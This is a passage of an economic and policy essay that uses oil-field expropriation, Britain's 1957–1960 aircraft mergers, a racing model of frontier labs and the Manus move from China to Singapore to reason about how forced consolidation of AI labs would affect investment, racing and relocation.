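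In practice, pumping oil faster costs more per unit. Suppose a field holds 100 units of oil, each unit sells for 1, and extracting *q* units in one period costs *q*²/200. There are two periods and no interest. Before the second period, the state seizes the field with probability *p*. If it does, the owner receives a share *c* of the profit on the remaining oil.

In the first period, one more unit earns the owner 1 − *q*/100, the price minus the cost of pumping slightly faster. The same unit, kept for the second period, would earn *q*/100, because the more the owner has already taken out, the less there is to pump later and the cheaper each remaining unit is. But the owner collects all of that only if no seizure happens, so on average it is worth *q*/100 × (1 − *p*(1 − *c*)). The owner pumps until the two are equal, which gives

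*q* = 100 / (2 − *p*(1 − *c*))

| Chance of seizure, *p* | Owner's share after seizure, *c* | Extracted in period one | Left for period two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Compensation greatly reduces how much extra oil an owner pumps when it fears seizure. A 50 percent chance of seizure without compensation makes the owner pump a third more than usual, but with 80 percent compensation it pumps only 5 percent more. If Aramco's owners expected something like what they got, about half of their former profit, then *c* was about 0.5. Even if they had been certain of a takeover, they would have extracted 66.7, rather than the 100 they would have extracted with no compensation.

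Rushing also helps the owner little. With no threat, the field earns 75 over both periods. With an even chance of seizure without compensation, the owner can expect 56.25 by ignoring the threat and 58.3 by rushing. Rushing recovers only about a ninth of the loss from the threat because pumping faster is expensive. The state loses more from the rush than the owner gains, since it inherits a field with a third less oil.

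### Why a threat also stops investment

The field in that example already exists. Suppose instead that a company is deciding whether to build a plant that costs 60 and would return 100 next period. If there is a probability *p* that the state will seize the plant without compensation before it pays out, the expected return is 100 × (1 − *p*). That falls below 60 once *p* exceeds 0.4, and the company doesn't build. If compensation were 80 percent of the return, the company would build even if seizure were certain, because 80 is more than 60.

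Oil companies decide both whether to invest and how fast to extract. A company has to drill wells and lay pipelines before it can rush to extract oil, and one that fears expropriation may never start. The same threat can therefore raise output this year and lower it five years later, when the wells the company didn't drill would have been producing.

Aramco was planning to produce 11 million barrels a day and was waiting for the equipment it had ordered for this, which suggests its owners did not expect to lose everything soon. But an average Saudi well produced 12,000 barrels a day, compared with 18 for an American well, so at 50 cents a barrel it earned about $6,000 a day. Such wells may have paid for themselves so quickly that even owners who feared nationalization would have wanted more.

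### What the data show

*Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Deacon and Bohn, 2000) uses data from many countries to test which force is stronger. The working-paper version (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) gives the full design and results.

They had no direct measure of how secure owners felt, so they built one from 3,225 yearly observations of the share of output that countries invested. They estimated how that share varied with the type of government and with the frequency of revolutions, purges, assassinations, guerrilla war and constitutional change, after allowing for income, schooling and trade. The part of investment that politics accounted for became their index of ownership security. They then checked whether the index also predicted oil drilling, oil production and the loss of forests.

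For oil, the investment effect was stronger. Countries one standard deviation higher on the index, a sizeable but not extreme difference, drilled 46 percent more wells and pumped about 25 percent more from known reserves. They also invested 4.3 percentage points more of their national output, compared with an average of about 16 percent. Felling trees takes little equipment, and riskier countries lost more forest, which fits Long's pattern. One standard deviation on the index corresponded to a difference of 2.3 percentage points over five years, about half the average change.

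Bohn and Deacon's oil result is limited evidence about preemptive responses. Their index of ownership risk varied mostly between countries and changed slowly within them. When they gave each country its own baseline, so that only changes within countries counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Their result shows that countries where ownership is less secure have fewer wells and pump oil more slowly. A company that suddenly faces a threat of nationalization is in a different position because it has already drilled its wells.

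Bohn and Deacon also ran the production test on 25 countries one at a time. The security of ownership had a significant effect in seven. In four of these, output rose with security, but in Iran, Iraq and Oman it rose as ownership became less secure. Security in those three was very low and changed a lot, so they are the closest cases in the data to a new threat against an existing business. Production was also faster where assassinations and guerrilla war were common, but slower under undemocratic governments. Bohn and Deacon suggest that violence may signal a danger to the oil itself while the type of government signals a danger to the equipment, though they accept that other explanations are possible.

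Later studies have found both effects. James Cust and Torfinn Harding (2020) compared drilling on the two sides of national borders and found that companies prefer the side with better institutions. The geology should be similar on both sides, so the preference is unlikely to come from insecure countries having worse oil. Merrill and Orlando (2020) studied the Middle East and North Africa, where Bohn and Deacon's three exceptions lie, and linked political violence to faster extraction.

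### Which pattern fits an AI lab

An AI model is not much like an oil field, because selling access to it doesn't use it up. An oil company has a reason to hold back production, since it can't sell the same barrel twice, but a lab has no such reason to wait. The model also loses value over time, and if jhallard is right that it falls behind within a quarter, the lab already wants to sell as much access as its chips allow. A threat of seizure can't add much to that incentive, though it might lead a lab to release a finished model sooner, with less testing.

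Training the next model is more like building the plant, but it pays back much sooner. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that the government seizes a company without compensation. If a plant costs 60 and pays 100 after three years, the chance of losing it before it pays is about 49 percent, and the company doesn't build it. If a training run costs and pays the same but takes only six months, the chance is about 11 percent, and the lab goes ahead. A threat that would stop an oil company from drilling could therefore have little effect on training.

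Investments around the model that take longer to pay off are more exposed to a takeover. Anthropic's data-center leases, for example, run for five years. A lab that expected a takeover would want shorter contracts and might pay more per chip to get them. It could then keep training at full speed while scaling back its plans for later years.

A lab that expects forced consolidation might also neglect work whose benefits come late. In April 1977, Aramco injected 9.2 million barrels of water a day into its largest field to maintain pressure, while extracting 5.9 million barrels of oil. An owner about to lose the field has little reason to pay for that. In a lab, the equivalents would be long-term safety research, training junior staff and work on methods that won't reach a product for two years. These cost money now and mainly benefit whoever runs the lab later. This is a theoretical prediction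 that no data on labs support yet, but a government that wanted to inherit a healthy lab should care more about this neglect than about the release schedule.

jhallard thinks the trouble would start with investors, before the government had seized a single chip. Labs trade at perhaps 25 times their revenue while far from making a profit, and they have signed computing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that they can keep raising money. Once investors believe that the state might requisition what a lab owns, they pay less for its shares. The lab then raises less, the contracts look harder to honor, and that worries investors further. jhallard expects this to spread to the whole industry, whichever lab the government picks on.

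A small risk of seizure could greatly reduce a company's value. If a company's payouts grow steadily, its value is next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. With a required return of 10 percent and growth of 6 percent, the company is worth 25 times next year's payout. A 2 percent yearly chance of uncompensated seizure works roughly like adding two percentage points to the required return. That lowers the value to about 17 times the payout, a loss of about a third, even if the company keeps all its customers. The loss is smaller when investors expect their money back sooner, but investors in frontier labs are counting on profits further in the future.

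So far, Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026 have not stopped it from preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. That counts against the idea that any public quarrel with the government is enough to scare off capital. It is weaker evidence about a merger, because jhallard's argument depends on the fear of seizure. The oil evidence supports jhallard on the direction of the effect. Where ownership was insecure, the activity that fell most was drilling, which companies must pay for long before they see any return.

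Vernon's bargain may also turn against a lab more slowly than it did against Aramco. An oil field stays valuable after the company that discovered it leaves, but a government that seizes a model has to build another within months. As long as that requires much the same people, the lab keeps some of the bargaining power that an oil company lost permanently once its wells were drilled.

The oil companies are a poor guide to racing in one respect. Pumping faster got Aramco's owners more barrels before the takeover but no better position after it, which is why the rush in the worked example gained them so little. A lab that hopes to become the lead lab also has a later position to gain, so it could speed up even where Long's theory gives it no reason to.

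## Britain's aircraft mergers of 1957–1960 and the contest to be the lead firm

In the late 1950s, the British government wanted fewer, larger private aircraft companies, and it used a bomber contract to get them. Unlike Aramco's owners, the aircraft makers could compete for a good place in the company that replaced theirs. Of the historical cases, this one is closest to a plan to merge frontier labs around a lead lab.

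### A contract for merged firms only

Britain ended the Second World War with 27 airframe makers and eight engine makers. According to *The Formation of the British Aircraft Corporation*, a chapter of a company history, powerful figures, some of whom had founded the industry, ran most of these firms and did not want to share control with old competitors.

The government could put pressure on the aircraft makers because it paid for so much of their work. *World War to Cold War* (Nahum 2002), a doctoral thesis, finds that very few postwar aircraft projects, military or civil, went ahead unless the Ministry of Supply underwrote the financial risk. In a 1957 White Paper, Duncan Sandys, the defense minister, predicted that missiles would replace manned aircraft. The government canceled every military aircraft project except the Lightning fighter and a replacement for the Canberra bomber. The makers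 had enough orders to last into the early 1960s, but after that the Canberra replacement was the only large military job in sight.

On September 16, 1957, officials called the industry's senior managers to the ministry and told them this contract would go only to a consortium. BAE Systems' *BAC TSR 2* places this condition in the aircraft's 1956 requirement, but that seems too early because companies were still submitting designs individually in the spring of 1957.

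Ministers used milder words in public. Aubrey Jones, the minister of supply, told the House of Commons in December that the government would judge a bidder's technical and financial resources as well as its design, and that a winner that fell short on its own would have to work with other contractors (Hansard, 1957). The following May he said it would be "fruitless" to go on paying for aeronautical research unless the industry reorganized (Hansard, 1958). The company history describes this as an announcement that only merging firms would get money, but Jones did not go that far in the House. The managers may well have heard the stronger version in private.

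Jones threatened to withhold money but ruled out taking ownership. He called aircraft making "the worst possible candidate for nationalisation". Some people in the industry still worried about nationalisation. In February 1958 the staff magazine of Avro, a bomber maker, wrote of a "Shadow of Nationalisation hanging over us", according to the Avro Heritage Museum.

In November 1959 the Labour politician Emanuel Shinwell asked Sandys, by then minister of aviation, whether he would force unwilling firms to merge. Sandys said no, adding that his party preferred persuasion. Shinwell then suggested refusing orders to firms that would not cooperate, and Sandys replied that this was a strange way to get cooperation (Hansard, *Aircraft Industry Reorganisation*). Refusing orders was close to what the government had been doing for two years. *Offers They Couldn't Refuse*, a recorded lecture on the mergers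 (Hayward, 2020), takes its title from the firms' lack of choice.

### Who led, and who joined whom

Eight companies submitted 13 designs for the bomber, and by February 1958 officials had narrowed the field to Hawker Siddeley, Vickers-Armstrongs and English Electric. English Electric had the strongest record, having built the Canberra and the Mach 2 Lightning, while Vickers had never built a truly supersonic aircraft. English Electric's proposal included a separate platform with sixty lift-jets to raise the bomber vertically.

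Vickers offered a plan for the whole system, including the electronics, ground equipment and supplies the aircraft would need. Officials liked the plan and had doubts about English Electric's management. On January 1, 1959, the government announced that Vickers would build the aircraft, soon known as the TSR-2, with English Electric as its subcontractor. English Electric's engineers still thought they should have been in charge. *TSR-2* (Hayward, 2023) describes tension between the design teams under Frederick Page at English Electric and Sir George Edwards at Vickers. Vickers built the front of the airframe, and English Electric built the wings and rear.

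Hawker Siddeley was a loose group whose member companies competed with one another. Avro had lost an earlier bomber project and thought it was the natural leader for the new one. Hawker alone submitted three similar designs, according to The Aviationist's *The Promising Beginning and Sudden End of the BAC TSR.2* (2025). Officials had reportedly decided against the group by August 1958 but had not announced it, so Hawker's last proposals had no real chance.

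With the contract settled, the firms competed for partners. Vickers and English Electric wanted another major company with solid work of its own, and they courted de Havilland, whose Trident airliner looked promising. De Havilland was also talking to Hawker Siddeley. When its talks with Vickers and English Electric broke down in late 1959, Sandys told Aubrey Burke of de Havilland that an independent company would get no help. After Burke left the room, Sandys reportedly admitted that he would not let de Havilland die. On December 17 the boards of Hawker Siddeley and de Havilland announced that they would merge, according to *Pattern of the Industry* (1960), a trade journal's report.

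That left the Bristol Aeroplane Company without a partner. Two years earlier, Bristol had tried to win an order by merging early. It and Hawker Siddeley offered to set up a joint company at once to build a short-range jet for British European Airways, according to The Press' *Aircraft Merger* (1957). By October 1959, Bristol's chairman admitted that its aircraft business was virtually in liquidation, after losses of £7–8 million on the Britannia airliner. Only an advance payment from Sweden for missiles kept the company out of bankruptcy. Hawker Siddeley lost interest in Bristol once it had de Havilland, and Bristol turned to Vickers and English Electric.

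In January 1960 Vickers, English Electric and Bristol announced a joint company. Vickers and English Electric would each own 40 percent and Bristol 20 percent, according to a contemporary newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. Bristol had a strong team working on a supersonic airliner, the future Concorde, but was close to ruin when it entered the negotiations.

### What the government had by 1960, and what became of the bomber

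On February 15, 1960, Sandys told the Commons that the new industry would have two groups making airframes and missiles, two making engines and one making helicopters, and that the regrouping was "virtually completed". The government would concentrate its orders on those five, though it could still buy elsewhere for specialized needs or reasons of public policy. Asked whether the government would buy shares in the groups, Sandys said no. The government would help to launch promising civil aircraft and take part of the proceeds from their sales (Hansard (1960)). In March he said he had told the airframe groups which projects he thought deserved support, and on what terms (Hansard (1960)).

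Handley Page, another bomber maker, declined to join either airframe group, but the threat had persuaded most of the industry to merge even though no law backed it.

The British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) officially began in June 1960 according to the company history, or on July 18 according to the Science Museum Group's *British Aircraft Corporation*. It had 30,000 employees. Its first chairman, Lord Portal, had run the Royal Air Force during the war and belonged to neither of the main partners. The main partners each supplied a deputy chairman. But Edwards, from Vickers, took charge of aircraft, and from 1961 was chairman and managing director of BAC's operating company.

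Vickers therefore got no more shares for leading the TSR-2 than English Electric got as its subcontractor, so English Electric's owners lost little by coming second. Vickers's managers and engineers gained more than its shareholders did, because one of their own ran the merged business.

The TSR-2 first flew on September 27, 1964. One aircraft made 24 test flights before the government canceled the project in 1965 because of rising costs and rivalry between the armed services over what Britain needed. Although the ministry had picked a lead firm, it hired some of the other contractors itself, and the resulting confusion added to the cost. Roland Beamont, who piloted the first flight, complained that officials had dismissed the practical solution of letting one prime contractor manage the whole program. The Canberra, which the TSR-2 was supposed to replace, stayed in service until 2006.

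The cancellation is weak evidence against the mergers, since an independent Vickers would have faced the same ministry and specification, but it does show that a government can choose a lead firm and then not let it lead.

### Why rank becomes a prize

When rival owners expect a merger, each has a reason to want their company to be the strongest when it happens. The strongest company is likely to supply the merged firm's managers and methods, and its owners may get more of the shares. So the rivals all spend money to get ahead, even if being ahead would otherwise be worth little to them.

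A simple contest makes the size of the effect clear. Two firms expect to merge. Leading the merged company is worth 80 and following is worth 20. Each firm's chance of leading equals its share of their total effort, so a firm that spends *x* against a rival's *y* can expect

20 + 60 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

One more unit of effort raises the firm's chance of leading by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², and leading is worth 60 more than following. The firm keeps spending until 60*y*/(*x* + *y*)² falls to 1, the cost of that unit. The firms are alike, so they spend the same amount, and the condition becomes 60/(4*x*) = 1. Each spends 15, a quarter of the difference in value between leading and following.

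| Leading is worth | Following is worth | Each firm spends | Each firm can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 60 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The merged company is worth 100 in every row. In the first row, the two firms use up 30 of that competing to lead, and each still has an even chance of leading. Neither can safely stop, because a firm that spends nothing while its rival spends 15 is certain to be the follower and gets 20 instead of 35. If both get 50 whatever their rank, neither spends anything on the contest. Adding a third firm, with one leader on 80 and two followers on 20, raises total spending to 40.

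The British case fits the bottom rows better than the top one, since the two main partners ended up with equal shares. The companies competed with proposals and offers to possible partners, which cost far less than aircraft. They do not seem to have rushed aircraft into production to improve their rank. Some of the effort was also useful, because somebody would have had to produce a plan like the one that won Vickers the lead.

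Two AI labs in the same position would compete mainly with trained models, which cost billions of dollars and are risky to release in a hurry. Their rank would also be easier to see, because anyone can compare the models on public tests. Both differences suggest that the contest would cost more than the British one did.

A government would find it harder to put the same pressure on AI labs. Aircraft makers depended on the state for orders, whereas Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract. To push labs into merging, a government would have to withhold something they cannot do without, such as permission to sell their newest models. Engineers in the 1950s also had less choice than AI researchers have now. Ian Mikardo, a Labour member of Parliament, complained in 1957 that a large group of technologists at one factory had learned from a BBC news bulletin that they were losing their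 jobs. Jones said he did not know of the case. A lab that treated its researchers that way would lose them to competitors.

### A model of labs racing for a prize

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between labs in much more detail in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). The model has three labs in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

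A loss of control at any lab destroys what all the labs hope to own. More time reduces this danger, because safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later stage safer. The labs also compete for a single commercial prize, and each lab's chance of winning it depends on when it and its rivals finish. In the main scenario, the prize is worth half of the industry's final value, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

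When each lab chooses for itself, all three put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months, and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, at the level best for them jointly. Under that rule, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8 percent. Also requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance to 4.1 percent, but labs that race under the same safety requirement still face a 53.6 percent chance.

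The common rule in this comparison allows only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which nearly stops it. Gan's objective leaves out what customers would lose. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the labs finish in 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

Two forces make the labs go faster than the rule would allow. A lab that speeds up adds to everyone's danger but counts only a third of it, since the other two bear the rest. It also improves its own odds of winning the prize. Gan expresses both through the amount of danger a lab must avoid before it will accept one more month of delay. With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's final value, and a contest in which each month's lead matters by *κ*, that amount is

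*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 7.5 percent and *π* at one half, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule the labs accept the delay for only 0.25 percent. (These are percentages of accumulated hazard, a running total of monthly risk that stands at about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.)

How much of the extra danger the contest explains depends on which force Gan removes first:

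| Step | Catastrophe, contest removed first | Catastrophe, unshared danger removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 75% | 75% |
| One force removed | 12% | 33% |
| Both removed | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Contest's part of the fall | 91% | 39% |

The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The two orders give such different results because each force strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it causes will respond far more strongly to a given prize than one that counts all of it.

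Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from the behavior of real labs, and calls the result an illustrative scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and then chose the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be for labs to race at this speed, but it is not evidence that they do. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first, 20 percent if removed second and 44 percent on average. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no contest of this kind makes labs choose the assumed speed.

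Gan's finding that racing is riskier than the common rule is more robust than the estimate of how much riskier. It holds in every case Gan reports, including one with a takeoff twice as long. Restraint by one lab helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the others cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is one reason Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, to leave the race unchanged. In the model, labs also slow down if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can then get ahead.

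Gan's prize is commercial, and the model contains no government and no merger, so using it to predict what labs would do before a forced consolidation is an inference. It seems a reasonable one if the lab that is ahead at the time of the merger gets the leading role, because labs would then gain from speed in much the same way. But the plan would intensify the race only if it added to the prize. Owners who expect a merger may also expect to lose the commercial prize they are racing for now, and a plan that split the merged company evenly could leave them with less to race for than before.

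In one of Gan's variations, the prize is worth a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half. The labs then devote only 8 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. In another, the prize is worth three quarters, the labs devote 95 percent, the most they can, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

With two labs instead of three, the race takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With only one lab, the formula gives a 0.25 percent chance, the same as under the common rule. A merger could therefore raise the danger while the labs compete to lead the merged firm, then lower it once the merger is complete.

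### Competing for officials' favor

A lab can compete by winning officials' favor as well as by being the best. Adam Thierer, in his R Street Institute critique of AI nationalization, predicts a "race to curry favor with government officials", in which the companies that win protection use it to keep newcomers out. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn in the late 1970s to help fix the board, and Kahn concluded that the industry's hold on it was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would work.

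The British mergers support part of this. By March 1960 government support for the two airframe groups' projects depended on one minister's opinion of them, and Vickers had won the TSR-2 partly by giving officials the kind of plan they wanted. Thierer is mainly worried about state ownership, but the British government owned no part of BAC, so a powerful customer can have a similar effect without ownership. Nahum argues that the ministry's patronage delayed the growth of an entrepreneurial culture in British aviation. But that patronage went back to the war, so the mergers cannot have caused it.

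A government could try to avoid both kinds of contest by naming the lead lab early and refusing to reconsider, since competing is only worthwhile while it might change the result. English Electric resented being placed behind Vickers, but within about a year it had agreed to form a joint company with Vickers. The government would have to announce its decision publicly. When officials quietly dropped Hawker Siddeley, the company kept working on a bid that had already failed.

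The choice of lead firm would also have to last, which is harder in AI. An aircraft contract could fix the firms' ranking for years, but an AI lab that is ahead in January may be behind by the summer, which would tempt officials to change their minds. Suppose the two firms in the worked example think there is a one-in-three chance that officials will reopen the choice. The contest is then worth a third as much, and each firm spends 5 now to prepare for it.

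Choosing the lead firm early has another drawback, because the losing labs find out at once. In the open contest each firm could expect 35 after paying for its efforts, while a firm that officials have already named as the follower can expect 20. If moving abroad or fighting the merger in court would leave the owners with 30, they would stay in the contest while it was open and leave or sue once it was settled.

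## Manus: an AI company that moved from China to Singapore

An AI company that owns little besides software has a better chance of moving abroad to avoid a merger than a British aircraft maker, which could hardly have moved its factories. Manus, a Chinese startup, moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and sold itself to Meta that December. Four months later the Chinese government ordered Meta to give the company up, and Meta complied.

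Nobody had threatened to merge or nationalize Manus, but a lab trying to escape a takeover would face the same kinds of state power.

### From Wuhan to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, does not train its own AI model. The agent runs on Western language models, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). The company therefore had much less to move than a frontier lab would.

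Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case, traces the company back to Wuhan, where Xiao Hong founded an earlier software business around 2015. Engineers at a Beijing company set up in 2022 reportedly developed the first version of Manus. The founders added a Singapore company around 2023 and released the product in March 2025.

State media and Wuhan's local government praised Manus as "the next DeepSeek", according to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026). Then Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million. The US Treasury began asking whether the deal broke American restrictions on funding Chinese AI. Within months Manus had closed its Wuhan and Beijing offices, deleted its Chinese social media account and blocked Chinese users from its website. Its headquarters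 and all three founders moved to Singapore.

Accounts of what happened to the staff differ. The Internet Governance Project writes that Manus fired its Chinese employees except for a core team, while Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reports that it relocated its China-based staff, eliminating dozens of jobs. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

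The reported motives were mostly financial. Moving helped Manus get around the American investment restrictions and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* adds that a neutral address would make it easier to raise its next funding round. Some Chinese companies also expand abroad to get advanced chips that they can't get at home because of American export controls. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has added AI capacity in Malaysia for this reason, but chips probably mattered less to Manus, which used other firms' models.

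Such a move is commonly called "Singapore-washing," in which a Chinese company shifts its headquarters or legal home to Singapore so that foreign investors, customers and regulators will treat it as less Chinese. Fortune (2026) names TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein among the companies that have moved all or part of their business there.

On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, though neither side disclosed it. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that it would wind down what was left of Manus's business in China.

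### The order to undo the sale

China's Ministry of Commerce said on January 8, 2026 that it would check whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers, outbound investment, data and cross-border mergers. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

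It is unclear whether the founders were under an exit ban, an order that stops a particular person from leaving a country. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance, and the foreign ministry told reporters it knew nothing about a ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). The difference may not have mattered much in practice, since a founder whose company is under investigation would take a large risk by trying to leave despite the guidance.

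On April 27 the planning agency's security-review office prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to reverse it. The published decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons, and Chinese law does not allow an appeal. When the decision was issued, Manus employees were reportedly already working from Meta's offices in Singapore.

Meta said that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", but it began to separate the two companies. It barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since the sale. Those users could back up their files first, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume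 independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Manus formally resumed independent operations on September 1, with its founders in charge.

Earlier shareholders including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) reportedly bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Its annualized revenue was about $500 million in June, up from $100 million when Meta bought it, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

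The new round valued Manus at about $4 billion, twice what Meta had reportedly paid. But Meta paid about 20 times annual revenue, while the October investors paid about 8 times. The multiple may have fallen partly because Beijing's hold over the company now makes a foreign buyer hard to imagine. Competition is another explanation. 张 notes in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投* that OpenAI and Anthropic now build agents into their main products, which leaves less room for a separate agent company.

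Manus has also started to move back to China. On the day it announced the October round, it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. It is also building a team to make a product for the Chinese market. It has reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would allow a Hong Kong listing in 2027 or later.

### How Beijing reached a Singapore company

China issued the order under its foreign-investment security review rules, which took effect in 2021. A foreign investor must notify the government before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last one. If officials prohibit a deal that has already been completed, the investor must dispose of what it bought and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

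Although the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, Chinese law also covers indirect investment. The decision referred to the acquisition of the "Manus project" rather than to shares in any company. Chambers infers that regulators treated the product, the team and the move to Singapore as one continuous undertaking that had begun in China, but the decision did not include an explanation.

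Meta and Manus had not filed for review. According to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Withers, most foreign investors saw little point in filing because the rules set no specific penalty for not filing. The worst that could happen was an order to undo the deal, and the government had never publicly issued one under the 2021 rules.

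The role of export rules is less certain. Withers thinks Manus's reasoning software probably counted as a restricted recommendation technology. Chambers points out that the catalog's entry on AI interfaces covers only those designed for Chinese and minority languages, and that no public evidence shows Manus's technology fell under it. The ministry listed export control as something to check but never announced a violation.

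Beijing's most direct leverage was that two of the company's three founders were in China and unable to leave, so it did not need any power over the Singapore company itself. It also had some hold over Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) suggests this is one reason Meta did not fight the order.

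| Part of the business | Position in December 2025 | What Beijing could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Singapore | Little, except through its owners |
| Staff | Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco | Two founders, once they came to Beijing |
| Product and customers | Abroad, with Chinese users blocked | Almost nothing |
| Technology | In use abroad | Its development in China, as grounds for a review |
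| Older Beijing company | China; Xiao held 28 percent in early 2025 | Full legal authority |
| Buyer | United States | Meta's advertising revenue from China |

Asia Times (2026) argues that Singapore-washing often moves only a company's address, while its engineers, code and data stay in China. Manus went much further, moving or dismissing its Chinese workforce and giving up its Chinese customers, but the Chinese government still got its way. Manus could not change where its engineers had built the product, and its founders still went to Beijing when officials summoned them. Nobody has reported why, but they may have expected to settle the matter by talking, or judged that refusing would be worse for colleagues and relatives still in China.

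Beijing undid Manus's sale to Meta but did not order the company to move back to China. It had reportedly approved the relocation in 2025 and left Manus alone in Singapore until the Meta deal. According to Asia Times, Beijing tolerates a foreign headquarters as long as core technology, data and intellectual property are not transferred. Relocating therefore gave Manus a foreign base and foreign money for a few months, but the company still was not free to choose its next owner.

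A frontier lab would find it harder to relocate than Manus did. It has thousands of employees and needs far more computing power, and an American president could use emergency powers to stop transfers before they happened instead of reversing them afterwards. But a foreign government that took in a fleeing lab would have less reason to hand it back than Meta had to give up Manus, because Meta had a large business to protect in the country that gave the order.

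### Beijing's case and the objections

The decision gave no reasons, so others have had to make Beijing's case. Chambers takes the view of a Chinese disputes lawyer that startups in China have the advantage of cheap engineers and electricity, plentiful data and good infrastructure. If they sell to a large American company as soon as they succeed, China loses its most promising companies just as it starts to benefit from that support. The purchase might also remove a future competitor.

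Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) that regulators probably also feared losing user data linked to China and saw the Singapore move as an attempt to avoid their rules. China could also point to the United States, which forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business over similar worries about data and foreign control. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law behind that sale.

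The founders have not publicly disputed the order. In its September statement, Manus thanked users for their patience and did not mention the order. Two of the founders had recently been told not to leave China, so their silence is poor evidence that they agreed with it.

Others have raised objections. Meta maintains that it broke no law, and Singapore's government said the episode had not violated local law. If Beijing really did approve the move, it is hard to call it evasion. The procedure was also much worse than in TikTok's case. ByteDance could read a congressional report explaining the law and argue its case up to the Supreme Court, whereas Meta and Manus got one sentence. And investors still can't tell how much of a connection to China brings a company under review, as Chambers concedes.

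The industrial argument is the strongest part of Beijing's case, but it would let the government veto almost any sale of a successful Chinese startup to a foreign buyer, since nearly all such startups have used Chinese engineers and infrastructure.

### What other Chinese AI companies did next

The government soon extended its control to investment. Bloomberg reported that by late April, officials had told the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American capital without explicit approval, and planned to require ByteDance to get permission before approving sales of existing shares to American investors. The securities regulator had already become reluctant to let "red chips", companies incorporated abroad that own Chinese businesses, list in Hong Kong. It reportedly cleared one in the first quarter of 2026, down from about 20 in a comparable period of 2025.

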